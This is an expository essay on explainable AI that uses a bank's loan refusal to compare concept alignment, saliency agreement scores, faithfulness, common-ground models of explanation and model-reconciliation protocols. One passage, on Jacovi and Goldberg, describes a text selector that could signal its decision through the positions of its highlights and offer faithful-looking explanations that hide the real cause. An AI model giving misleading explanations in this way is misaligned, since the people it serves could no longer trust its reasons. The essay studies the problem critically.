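Suppose a lender's network has a variable that its developers call "income". If the variable also rises when the applicant lives in a low-default area, it violates D1. If it depends on income alone but is high for middling incomes and low for all others, it violates D2, and nobody could easily tell from its value whether an applicant was rich or poor. Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 is equivalent to disentanglement, a property that researchers often associate with interpretability. Disentanglement does not guarantee that a variable is easy to understand, since the second version of "income" is disentangled but still hard to interpret.

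Violations of D1 can make an explanation misleading even when every word in it is familiar. If the "income" variable carries information about postcodes, the explanation "we refused you because of your income" may describe the network's calculation correctly but hide the effect of the applicant's address. Researchers call this concept leakage. It can occur even when the developers trained the variable on correctly labelled examples, but it cannot occur in an aligned representation.

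Some concepts depend on each other. For example, heating a piece of metal changes its colour, and this is part of what people understand by temperature. Suppose a machine's variables for temperature and colour each match the human concept, but its causal model doesn't link them. Its predictions about what heating the metal does would then differ from the person's.

Marconato and colleagues don't think alignment is enough for a person to understand an explanation, because people can be inattentive, confused or overloaded with information. The loan example shows another reason. The bank and the woman mean the same thing by "postcode", "income" and "debt", so their vocabularies are perfectly aligned, but the overlap between what they consider relevant to her refusal is 0. Their shared vocabulary lets the bank tell her about this disagreement but doesn't remove it.

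They don't think perfect alignment is necessary either. People often communicate well without attaching exactly the same meaning to a word, and only the concepts that appear in explanations have to match. If a system sorts apples into ripe and unripe, the system and the person need to have the same concept of "red" but not of "blue".

This kind of alignment is also harder to measure than overlap. One test checks whether a linear formula can recover each human concept from the machine's variables, with each variable used for only one concept. The test can miss variables that satisfy D2 but whose relationship to the concept is a curve rather than a straight line. For concepts that influence one another, such as temperature and colour, Marconato and colleagues found no suitable measure.

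### Teaching grandmasters new concepts

A person who has no concept for a feature cannot list it as relevant or draw a mask around it. Overlap scores therefore don't distinguish a feature the person has never thought of from one they know about and dismiss. A better test is whether the person can use the feature after seeing examples of it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tries this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and is stronger than any human.

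"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" uses M for the concepts that machines represent and H for those that humans have, and looks for concepts in M − H, which only machines have. A postcode would not qualify, since people already know what it is. The paper represents a concept as a vector, a direction in the network's internal activity. Its method compares the sequence of moves that AlphaZero rates best with worse sequences from the same search, and finds the simplest vector that scores the best sequence at least as high as the others at every step, or at least as low if the plan is to avoid something. The paper applies this method to positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero choose different moves.

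Many of the vectors were useless or represented familiar ideas, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters:

- Teachability: an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the full version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, had to improve on new positions after training on examples of the concept. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- Novelty: patterns from AlphaZero's own games had to reproduce the vector more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

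Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts were kept. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on some of these concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, without names or descriptions of the concepts, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
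|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on 8, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right for a study of four grandmasters and about a hundred puzzles. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. In tests on the earlier version of AlphaZero, training on randomly chosen positions helped much less than training on examples of a concept. A similar comparison for the grandmasters would have shown whether they had learned these particular concepts.

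It is also unclear whether the grandmasters lacked the concepts altogether. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the enemy king, then retreated it to that square. That weakness later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile. Grandmasters know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but AlphaZero combined them in a way that breaks the usual principles. Schut and colleagues suspect that people and AlphaZero differ in which concepts they associate with which positions. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts could be recovered from the network, so some of what looks like a missing concept may be a different weighting of familiar ones.

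### What a low score shows

When a saliency map and a human mask disagree, the cause may be the model, the explanation method or the person who drew the mask. Baniecki and colleagues showed how much the model can matter. They trained a network to recognise lung conditions in chest X-rays and then made two variants of it. They trained one variant so that its Grad-CAM maps fell inside the regions that radiologists had marked, and the other so that its maps fell outside them. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, all three networks were about equally accurate. Yet their hit rates, the share of images in which the most highlighted point lies inside the mask, were very different:

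| Network | Accuracy (AUC: 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Trained to highlight inside the mask | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Trained to highlight outside the mask | 0.83 | 0.03 |

The explanation method was Grad-CAM each time, so the original hit rate of 0.11 does not show that Grad-CAM is a bad method. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such scores measure the model and the method together. But they trained the networks on the maps themselves, so we can't tell how much each variant came to rely on different parts of the X-ray and how much only its maps changed.

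The results also depend on the attribution method. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests attribution methods on questions about computer-generated scenes, using the object each question is about as the mask. In one comparison, the average rank accuracy was 0.72 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes importance back through the network one layer at a time, and 0.52 for Guided Grad-CAM.

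The human side of the comparison can be flawed in several ways. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises comparing a model's explanation with a single human one, because people can have different but equally valid reasons for the same judgement. The person may also be wrong about the system, as the refused woman is. Or the person may be right about the world but not know what the model needs. For example, a doctor may leave age off the list because it is unrelated to the disease, although the model uses it to interpret blood pressure.

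Researchers can narrow down the cause of a low score by changing one part at a time. If the score rises when they apply another method to the same model, the first method may be the cause. If several experts draw very different masks, no single mask is a good standard. The most informative check is to use a model whose workings are already known. The bank's rule is such a model, so we can say that the woman's score of 0 comes from her mistaken belief and not from a bad explanation.

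### Whether explanations should match expectations

Many researchers nevertheless treat agreement with people as a mark of a good explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists plausibility among the desirable properties and notes that most earlier lists include it in some form.

The loan example shows the danger of using this overlap as a score. The true letter names only the postcode, so its overlap with the features the woman considers relevant is 0. The false letter, which says that her income fell just short, has an overlap of 1/2. A bank that adjusted its letters to raise this score would end up sending false ones. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives the general reason, which is that these scores compare an explanation with prior knowledge that is independent of the model. When a model works in a way that people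 don't expect, for example by recognising objects from their texture, a faithful explanation will score badly.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, also object on ethical grounds. The explainer may want to persuade, but the explainee wants to understand how the system reached its decision and judge for herself whether its reasons were good. If the system is wrong, a persuasive explanation makes the mistake harder to notice.

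They also argue that faithfulness, as researchers usually define it, is not enough. They examine systems in which a selector highlights some words in a text and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone, which is why researchers call the highlights faithful. But suppose the selector has learned to associate the word "Iran" with bad reviews, and it receives a mostly favourable review of a film about Iranian history. The reviewer was disappointed only by the film's length, but the selector passes on just the word "disappointed", so the predictor calls the review negative. The highlight makes the error look like an innocent misreading, when in fact the word "Iran" determined the result.

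The selector could signal its decision through the position of the highlights. To see whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to guess a system's decisions from the highlighting pattern, without the words. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, the network guessed correctly 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another. The usual definition of faithfulness allows predictors to use the pattern, though these results do not prove that they did.

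Their remedy is to require that a faithful explanation also be human-aligned, meaning that the system must work the way people naturally assume when they see the explanation. One proposed design first makes the decision from the full text, then selects words and checks that these words alone would lead to the same decision. People can correctly read such highlights as evidence for the decision, though not as everything that influenced it.

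An explanation is human-aligned in this sense if people understand the system's reasons correctly, even if they disagree with them. "Your postcode was the reason" meets this standard if the woman takes it to mean that her postcode determined the decision, and it did, even if she finds that absurd. Human alignment is therefore a better target than plausibility, but it is harder to test because someone has to find out what people assume.

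Defenders of plausibility can reply that people have to make sense of an explanation before it can help them. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) therefore argues that plausibility is a prerequisite for intelligibility. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) accept that agreement with people does not make an explanation correct, but say that explanations closer to people's expectations are easier to understand. This is a good reason to prefer the more expected of two equally faithful explanations. For example, the bank could tell the woman "your income and debt were fine, but your postcode is outside our low-default areas", or send her the rule in logical notation. Both are true, but the first is easier to follow because it starts from what she already believes.

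However, Zhou and colleagues' own results show that people can also read too much into an explanation that looks right. They studied a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, SHAP gave "memorable" a high score of 0.48 and "for" a score near zero, as one would expect. But only 3.1% of even more positive words, such as "flawless", scored at least as high as "memorable", although it would be natural to conclude from this review that they all did. The model also didn't reliably ignore words like "the" and "of", which scored outside the range from −0.05 to 0.05 more than a third of the time. If people read a saliency map by comparing it with the one they would have drawn, a map that matches may only confirm what they already think.

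Zhou and colleagues add that an explanation can also help people by correcting their expectations, for example by showing that punctuation affects a prediction. An agreement score penalizes such explanations. Plausibility is therefore useful for deciding how to word a true explanation, but not for deciding which features it should name. Even using it as a tie-breaker requires independent evidence that the explanations are equally faithful, which is easy to get for the bank's rule but hard for a large neural network.

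### Explanations that produce the prediction

In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) use "aligned explanation" in a new sense, for attributions from which the model computes its prediction rather than ones that another method estimates afterwards. This sense does not involve a person's expectations, but it does require that the attributions be part of the model, lead directly to the prediction through a simple operation, and apply to features that people can interpret.

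| Source | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Marconato and colleagues | What the person and the machine mean by a concept |
| Prasad and colleagues | How much people expect each word to matter and how much it does |
| Baniecki and colleagues | The region the explanation highlights and the region a person marked |
| Jacovi and Goldberg | How the system works and how people assume it works when they see the explanation |
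| Lobet and Chiaromonte | The attributions and the calculation that produces the prediction |

Lobet and Chiaromonte's networks calculate a separate set of weights for each input x and then add up the weighted features:

prediction = a + Σ wᵢ(x) zᵢ

Here a is a constant, zᵢ is the value of feature i, and wᵢ(x) is its weight for this input. They separately measure agreement with expert annotations, which they call meaningfulness. One of their networks classified images accurately and satisfied their definition of alignment, but did little better than chance at highlighting the right objects.

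This definition rules out explanations invented after the decision, but it does not guarantee that the attributions identify the feature that made the difference. Suppose a lender's network gives weight to only one feature, z, which is 1 if the applicant's debt is low and 0 otherwise. The weight is +1 if her postcode is in a low-default area and −1 if it is not, and the lender refuses anyone with a negative total. The refused woman's total is −1, all of it from her low debt. The attribution is part of the model, leads directly to the prediction and applies to a feature that she understands. But it presents her low debt as the reason for the refusal, when a different postcode would have reversed the decision. Lobet and Chiaromonte recognise that the features an attribution highlights can differ from those that determine its weights, and use a separate test, robustness, to check whether an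 explanation depends on context that it does not highlight.

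## Explanation as agreement on features and on why they matter

Once the bank knows how the refused woman's view of the decision differs from its own, it still has to resolve the difference. Baber and colleagues call this process explanation. In their model, the explainer and the explainee have to agree, at least roughly, on which features of a situation matter and why. This alignment of relevance is unrelated to aligning an AI's goals with human values.

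### Common ground and frames

The model draws on two older theories. One is the psychologist Herbert Clark's theory of common ground, which is roughly what the people in a conversation take themselves to share. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, argue that asking a question takes more than saying the words. The speaker and the listener must both come to believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Suppose the bank's clerk tells the woman "It was your postcode", and she answers that she will send proof of her address. Her answer shows that she has taken the problem for a clerical error, so the clerk has to explain again. A report by Baber's team for CREST, a British research centre on security threats, defines explanation as the process that establishes and maintains common ground, including between people and AI.

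The other source is the data-frame theory, which Gary Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman introduced in 2006 to describe how people make sense of events. Klein's *Data-Frame Theory* defines a frame as an explanatory structure that accounts for the data and guides the search for more. People fit data into a frame and also fit a frame around the data. The woman's frame might be "banks lend to people with sound finances". The bank's refusal does not fit it, so she can look for a clerical error that would let her keep the frame, or for a better frame.

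Baber and colleagues apply this account of sensemaking to two parties at once. They call data "features" and frames "relevance", because "data" and "frame" already have narrower meanings in AI. They take the word "relevance" from Sperber and Wilson, but use it to mean a person's reason for selecting certain features.

### Situation models and definitions of relevance

In the formal model, a situation S is a set of features. The explainer X₁ and the explainee X₂ each attend to some of them, and each party's selection is its situation model, written Sx₁ or Sx₂. Each party also has a definition of relevance, Rx₁ or Rx₂, which can rest on any of four things:

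- Features: one or two features on their own, such as a postcode.
- Clusters: features that typically occur together, such as certain postcodes and missed payments.
- Beliefs: reasons why a cluster occurs, which also allow predictions. The bank might believe that jobs are less secure in some areas.
- Policies: links between a situation and an action, such as "refuse everyone outside the low-default areas".

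An explanation brings the explainer's and explainee's situation models and definitions of relevance closer together, often to encourage the explainee to act. *Kool Aid and Snake Oil*, a talk by Baber that presents an earlier version of the model, compares three pairs of people. Two colleagues with the same training and experience already see a situation in the same way. A teacher and a pupil may be looking at the same features, but the teacher has to change the pupil's idea of why they matter. A doctor has to do the same with a patient and also wants the patient to act on the explanation. The patient doesn't need the doctor's whole theory of the disease, because the explainee's definition of relevance only has to overlap with part of the explainer's. Baber and colleagues describe all the relations in their model as partial, provisional and approximate, so the parties have to keep checking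 them.

The bank's situation model contains income, debt and postcode, while the refused woman's contains only income and debt. Telling her about the postcode makes the two models match. She may still object that her address has no bearing on whether she repays a loan, which is a disagreement about relevance. Another applicant might accept that a bank should avoid high-default areas but not realise that she lives in one. This applicant agrees with the bank about relevance and lacks only a fact about the situation.

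An exercise for intelligence analysts shows why agreement on the features may not be enough. In the evidence, boxes travel by yacht and van, and their contents are variously described as machine parts, electricals and shoeboxes of white powder. Two analysts can attend to all of these descriptions and still disagree, because one believes there are several cargoes and the other believes there is one cargo with misleading labels. The second analyst has to explain why the labels might be false, perhaps to persuade the first to request forensic reports on the boxes. Baber and colleagues accept that such attempts can fail. A jury, for instance, may accept that the descriptions exist but reject the belief that the boxes contained white powder.

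### Aligning and challenging

Either party can start an exchange, and it can concern the situation model or relevance. This gives four kinds of exchange, shown here with examples from the loan case:

| | Align | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Situation model | The explainer draws attention to certain features: "We also looked at your postcode." | The explainee disputes the features and asks for clarification: "Why didn't you look at my payment record?" |
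| Relevance | The explainer gives the rationale: "Borrowers in your area default more often." | The explainee offers another definition of relevance or asks a what-if question: "What if I lived in the next street?" |

Baber and colleagues argue that most explainable AI supports only the "align" column, and often only its first row. The system presents the features it used, and the person has to work out why those features matter. They find the same one-way view in a definition by the AI researcher Pat Langley, in which a system is asked why one solution ranks above others and explains why that solution is preferable. Since the person cannot object, alignment means accepting the system's view.

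Baber and colleagues' examples include a stock-market monitor that shows traders which features triggered an alert. Traders can't question the beliefs behind the alert and have to investigate further using other sources. A loan-underwriting system does better because it lists its rules, marks each one as met or breached, and adds a clear written explanation. However, Baber and colleagues could not tell whether a user could ask what would happen if the applicant changed something. Some robots can justify their choice of action, which supports alignment, but researchers have paid less attention to how a person might dispute the justification.

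A handful of examples cannot show how common the problem is. Existing counterfactual explanations also answer a kind of what-if question, although the system usually chooses which one. A systematic review, *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), does support the broader complaint. It describes how researchers have treated explanation mainly as a problem of algorithms, leaving a gap between those algorithms and their use in practice. Chatbots now make it easy to object to an explanation, but a fluent reply answers the objection only if the reply depends on how the system reached its decision.

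### The road-traffic task

Baber and colleagues apply their model to an experiment on traffic control. In *Joint human-automation decision making in road traffic management*, Morar and Baber (2017) asked people to manage the traffic lights on ramps leading to a main road, with suggestions from a computer that was sometimes wrong. *Coping with Unreliable Automation* (Morar, 2018) gives the details. The screen showed a map, a graph of traffic on the ramp, a diagram of the ramps and a control panel with the computer's suggestion. The lights were supposed to let more cars through if, for example, many were waiting and few were getting through.

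Morar analysed the results of 19 students. The computer was right in 25% of trials in one condition and 81% in the other, and nobody told the students how they were doing. Morar introduced two kinds of fault. Sometimes the panels referred to different ramps, as if a sensor had failed, and sometimes the computer drew the wrong conclusion from the graph.

In the model's terms, the ramp and its traffic belong to the situation model, while the definition of congestion is a belief that determines their relevance. Baber and colleagues report a common error of each kind. Users missed differences between the ramp numbers, and they failed to notice that the computer had misread the graph, especially when the ramp numbers were also wrong. They often tried to confirm the computer's answer instead of using it to support their own decision. Baber and colleagues consider this especially risky when a computer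 is right a little over 80% of the time, because users then have to check its answers more closely than if it were always right or usually wrong.

Morar and Baber conclude that people tended to accept the more reliable computer's suggestions even when these were incorrect, but Morar's figures support a weaker claim. That computer made a wrong suggestion in three of every 16 trials, so a student who always answered correctly would have matched it in 81% of trials, which was also the median score. Average accuracy was 94%, or about one error in every 16 trials, so the students missed at most about a third of the wrong suggestions. A quarter of the match scores were above 85%, which could indicate undue trust. However, Morar had also excluded each student's slowest trials, and excluding one trial with a wrong suggestion from a set of 16 is enough to raise a perfect student's match from 81% to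 87%.

An earlier experiment in Morar's thesis gives much stronger evidence that people overlook the ramp numbers. Three traffic experts and 16 students had to accept a suggestion only if it fitted the graph and every panel referred to the same ramp. In eight trials, the suggestion fitted the graph but the panels referred to different ramps. The experts and the three best students answered nearly all of these correctly, while the other 13 students got about one of the eight right on average. Those 13 had checked the computer's reasoning and agreed with it without noticing that the information came from different ramps. This supports treating the situation model and relevance separately, since people can agree on what a graph means and still be wrong about which road it describes.

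In half the trials of the main experiment, the computer displayed a reason for its suggestion and the students had to select one for theirs. This did not improve accuracy, although Morar had expected it to. Median decision time rose from 6.0 to 9.5 seconds, and accuracy fell slightly when the computer was usually right. The fall was clearest when the computer answered first, with the median score dropping from 100% to 94%. Some students said afterwards that they had treated the form for selecting reasons as a separate task.

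Neither side in the experiment could respond to the other's reasons, so it was not an explanatory exchange. A defender of the model can point this out in reply, but it also means that the experiment did not test whether alignment works. Baber and colleagues described the experiment in their own terms afterwards, which shows that those terms can classify people's errors.

### Comparing preferences

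The students had no way to tell the computer what they considered relevant. *Human-centred explanations for artificial intelligence systems* (2024; in print in *Ergonomics*, 2025) presents a formal definition of human-centred explainable AI and an interface that lets users do this. Users indicate their preferences in a situation and compare them with those the recommender system used. After a user trial, the researchers concluded that people could understand how their preferences might influence the recommendations and might differ from the computer's.

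Unlike the traffic display, this brings the explainee's definition of relevance into the exchange. However, seeing that a system has different preferences is only the start of alignment. The woman could see that the bank prioritizes postcodes and still think this is wrong.

### How much agreement is enough

Baber and colleagues give no measure of agreement. For situation models, one could use the overlap with the features in the bank's rule, which is 2/3 for both the refused woman and her neighbour with high debt.

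Relevance is harder to measure because it can rest on features, clusters, beliefs or policies. If each party can state a policy as a rule, we can count how often the rules lead to the same decision. The refused woman's rule (sufficient income or low debt) and the neighbour's (both) each agree with the bank's in five of the eight combinations of features, so the two women get the same score again. But all of the refused woman's errors are about people outside the low-default areas, while most of the neighbour's are about people inside them. A list of the cases where the parties disagree would be more useful to an explainer than either score.

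Even people who agree on every decision can disagree about the reasons for it. The woman could learn to predict every decision while believing that the bank uses postcodes out of prejudice, when it actually uses them because of its figures on loan defaults. A measure of relevance would have to include people's reasons, and someone would have to decide which differences between reasons matter.

Finding out what is in a person's situation model is also difficult. Morar tracked the eye movements of seven people in the earlier experiment. On most trials, both the stronger and the weaker students looked at all four panels, but the weaker ones spent much more of their time on the graph than on the panels they needed only for comparing ramp numbers. Looking at a feature is evidence that someone saw it, but not that they used it.

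The model also leaves out part of Clark's theory. Two people can have the same information without it being common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* reserves "mutual" for common ground and uses "shared" more broadly. Suppose a friend has already told the woman about the bank's postcode rule. Her situation model matches the bank's, but the clerk doesn't know this and may explain the rule again. To represent this mistake, the model would need to include what each party believes about the other's situation model and definition of relevance.

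An experiment on common ground has to separate its effect from that of the information itself, so *Unconfounding Common Ground* proposes keeping the information constant and varying only whether it is common. For example, researchers could tell every applicant about the postcode rule, but in only half the cases tell the clerk that the applicant knows it. If the conversations went better in that half, common ground would have made a difference beyond the information.

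### Who should change

When a system's definition of relevance conflicts with a person's, the model does not determine which of the two should change. In an article for CREST, Baber describes a choice between adapting the system to the person and nudging the person towards the system. If a recommender suggests *Highlander 2* to someone who would hate it, the system should normally change. A health adviser might instead set goals or reminders to change what someone eats or drinks. Baber adds that nudging can succeed only if the system has a correct model of the best outcome and the person accepts it.

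In the loan case, who should change depends on the sense of "relevant". If the woman and the bank disagree about whether her postcode affected the decision, she should change her mind, because the bank's rule determines the answer. If they disagree about whether postcodes predict default, whoever the evidence contradicts should change, and that may be the bank, with its ten-year-old figures. If the clerk talks about default rates when the woman wants to know where else to apply, the clerk should adapt to her. The formal model uses a single R for all three senses, so no single rule about who should change would be right in every case. Adding a rule would require separating relevance to the decision model, to the outcome and to the explainee.

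One could also give more weight to the more reliable party. Morar describes experiments by Bahrami and colleagues in which two people who were about equally good at spotting a visual target did better together than either did alone, while unequal pairs did worse than their better member. Weighting requires some idea of who is more reliable, but people can learn this without feedback. The students in Morar's main experiment adjusted to the computer's reliability this way, as did the participants in a follow-up, *Ecological interface design, the proximity compatibility principle* (2019). In the CREST article, Baber reports a stricter rule, derived from a model of human decision-making, that a person with no other source of information should accept an AI's recommendation only if its confidence exceeds 94%. However, both approaches concern whose answer to accept, and a lender that predicts default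 very reliably can still misunderstand what an applicant is asking.

If the system should change, the person has to be able to explain things to it. *Talking back* (2025) explores how people's explanations of their own judgements can guide a machine-learning model towards concepts closer to theirs. A bank would still have to decide whether an applicant's explanation is a good enough reason to change its rule.

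### Whether the exchange ends

In the model, an exchange need not lead to agreement. The bank can cite its default figures, the woman can reply that they are out of date, and both can repeat themselves indefinitely. They may also fail to agree even if both are willing to compromise. For example, if she accepts that postcodes matter just as her complaint persuades the bank that they don't, the two have swapped positions and still disagree.

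Guaranteeing that the exchange ends would require rules for how each reply changes a party's situation model or definition of relevance. Under a very simple rule, the explainer mentions one overlooked feature at a time and the explainee always adds it to her situation model. With n features, the exchange ends after at most n steps. But the rule achieves this by removing the explainee's right to challenge, which Baber and colleagues consider essential. Asher and colleagues' challenge game keeps that right and still ends quickly, but only because the bank must correct or complete each claim honestly. Other procedures set an explicit stopping rule.

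Clark and Brennan's standard of understanding "sufficient for current purposes" could be used to decide when to stop explaining, but the parties may have different purposes. The clerk may want to finish the call, while the woman wants to know whether to complain to a regulator. Applying the standard this way would require deciding whose purpose counts.

### Agreeing on something false

The parties can also agree on a false explanation. Suppose the clerk wrongly believes that the bank refused the woman because her income fell just short of its threshold. She accepts this explanation and decides to earn more before reapplying. Both now attend to her income for the same reason, and the explanation has led to an action, so it succeeds by the model's standard even though the clerk is wrong about the bank's rule.

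The guidelines that accompany the model partly address this by recommending beliefs about features that can directly affect the situation or explain most of it. They also recommend that these beliefs be plausible, but plausibility is a poor test of truth. *AI and system developers*, guidance from the same research centre, CREST, warns that people are very good at inventing a rationale for any combination of features, particularly one that fits a story they already prefer, and that people find saliency maps intuitive but may infer the wrong strategy from them. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

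Requiring explanations to be true would add two conditions. The cited features must be relevant to the model under a stated definition, such as membership of a minimal sufficient reason. Any belief given as the rationale must also be true, or the explainer must present it only as the bank's belief. If the bank's figures are out of date, "We use postcodes because our figures show more defaults in your area" can still be an accurate account of its reasons, but "people in your area default more often" may be false. Checking the first condition requires access to the bank's model, and checking the second requires current data on defaults. The clerk and the woman may have neither, so they could agree completely without discovering a mistake.

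## Procedures by which a system and a person reach agreement

Baber and colleagues' model does not specify whether the bank or the woman it refused should change, or when they should stop talking. Computer scientists have proposed several procedures with explicit rules for this. In some, only the person's view of the system can change. In others, the system adapts to the person, or either can change. Letting both change suits a dispute in which the woman may be right, but it makes agreement harder to guarantee.

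### Correcting the person's model

Model reconciliation comes from automated planning, in which a program looks for the best sequence of actions to reach a goal. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) criticise explanations that justify a plan only in terms of the planner's own model, and call such explanations a soliloquy. The person watching may have a different model of the task, in which the planner's best plan looks wasteful or impossible.

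Let M_R be the robot's model and M_H the person's version of it. Each contains a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, with the cost of each action, what it requires and what it brings about. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan does not work there, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The robot's plan π* is the cheapest in its own model, but it puzzles the person if

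C(π*, M_H) > C*(M_H)

An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model, M_H, that are all consistent with the system's model, M_R, and bring the system's plan, π*, closer to optimal in the corrected model. The explanation is complete if π* is optimal in that model.

In the main example, a robot called Fetch has to carry a block to another place. It must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Its plan has four steps: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put the block down. The person expects only three, because she does not know that

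1. moving requires a tucked arm;
2. moving requires a lowered torso;
3. tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish four kinds of explanation:

| Kind | What it contains | For Fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference between the models | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Plan patch | Every difference that concerns an action in the plan | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Minimally complete | The fewest corrections that make the plan optimal | 1 |
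| Minimally monotonic | The fewest corrections that make the plan optimal and keep it so, whatever else the person learns about the robot's model | 2 and 3 |

Correction 1 is enough to make the person expect the robot's plan. But if she later learns correction 2 and still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, she will think the robot should have crouched as well, and the plan she had accepted will look impossible. Giving her corrections 2 and 3 instead prevents this. Crouching instead of tucking would then seem just as good to her, but the definition requires only that no plan cost less than the robot's, which is true if every action costs the same. Corrections 1 and 3 would also work, so there can be more than one minimally monotonic explanation.

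*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that the idea does not depend on how the models are represented, so it can be applied to the bank. Suppose a decision counts as explained when the person's version of the rule produces it. The refused woman then needs one correction, that approval also requires a low-default postcode. Her neighbour thinks the bank requires both sufficient income and low debt. This version already produces the neighbour's refusal, so her minimally complete explanation is empty. Asher and colleagues' account had the same gap. A minimally monotonic explanation closes it because the explanation must still hold after later corrections. If the neighbour later learned that sufficient income makes up for high debt, her version would predict approval, so the explanation has to mention the postcode from the start.

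Minimal explanations can be much shorter than a full list of differences. Chakraborti and colleagues deleted parts of the person's model at random in standard planning problems. With ten differences in a block-stacking task, two or three corrections were enough for completeness and three to five for monotonicity. But in a logistics task with five differences, nearly all of them were necessary. Finding the shortest explanation for one block-stacking problem took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

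The procedure assumes that the robot has the person's model, although Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would usually have to learn it. In practice, M_H is the designers' or the system's own estimate of her model. If that estimate is wrong, the explanation may address a mistake she never made and leave her actual mistake uncorrected. The procedure also assumes that she can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) acknowledges that people are not perfectly rational, but reports that studies have still found such explanations useful in many situations.

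People do not automatically explain in this minimal way. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), participants played a robot in a damaged building and explained its routes by marking up a teammate's outdated map. Twelve participants had to make the route correct and optimal on that map, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. Ten others also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. The maps had few differences, so marking them all took little effort. Many participants also added comments in their own words, and they were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

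### Acting as the person expects

A robot can avoid the need for an explanation by doing what the person expects. Planning researchers call this explicable behaviour. The robot looks for a plan π that works in its own model and whose cost in the person's model is close to the lowest possible:

C(π, M_H) ≈ C*(M_H)

A plan that matches the person's expectations may be inefficient for the robot, or may not exist. The Fetch robot, for example, cannot skip tucking its arm, even if the step looks odd to the person. Some planners therefore compare the drawbacks of a worse plan with the effort of explaining a better one.

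The explicable decision for the woman who was refused would be an approval, because her version of the rule predicts one. She would still believe that postcodes don't count, and might encourage a friend in the same street to apply. Explicable behaviour requires as much knowledge of the person's model as reconciliation does, but it doesn't correct the person's mistakes.

### Letting the person correct the robot

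Both approaches assume the robot's model is correct. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. Such a robot may record a drawer as open when its user can see it is closed.

Their procedure starts when the user asks why the robot cannot do something. A language model picks out the action and the object from the question and checks them against the robot's records in four steps:

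1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all?
2. Can it in fact already perform the action?
3. Has it located such an object in the room?
4. Is the action blocked because some requirement is missing, or has the robot never learned it?

The search stops when it finds an answer that accounts for the question, and the robot gives the user that answer. The robot doesn't need a complete model of her beliefs, because her question reveals some of them. If she asks why it can't pick up the purple mug, she must think there is one within reach.

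A user can accept the robot's explanation or object to it. If she says that the drawer is closed, the robot changes its record. If she insists that there is a purple mug, the robot runs a second check for it in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If it still can't find the mug, it adds the mug to its record because she says it is there. She can't teach the robot a new skill this way, because that usually takes an expert.

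Besch and colleagues implemented the system on a real robot and a simulated copy of it. Letting the user overrule the system makes sense when she can see the drawer. A bank could similarly let an applicant correct her address if she provides proof, but it could hardly let her overwrite her recorded income.

### The PXP protocol

A bank and an applicant need a procedure in which neither is presumed right. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) propose one called PXP in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*. Two parties take turns sending messages about a single case. Each message contains the sender's prediction, an explanation of it, and a tag showing how the sender responded to the last message. Neither party needs access to the other's beliefs beyond these messages.

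The receiver chooses the tag by comparing the other party's prediction and explanation with their own:

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions match | RATIFY | REVISE or REFUTE |
| Predictions differ | REVISE or REFUTE | REJECT |

When only the prediction or only the explanation agrees with the receiver's own, the receiver tries to learn from the message. If their new prediction and explanation both agree with the ones they received, they send REVISE. Otherwise they send REFUTE.

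PXP covers cases where a person's prediction is correct but her explanation is wrong. Suppose the bank's program opens with "refused, because the postcode is outside our low-default areas". The neighbour also predicts a refusal, but attributes it to her debt. If the message persuades her, she sends REVISE and the program replies with RATIFY. If not, she sends REFUTE, and since the bank's rule is fixed, the program can only send REFUTE in return.

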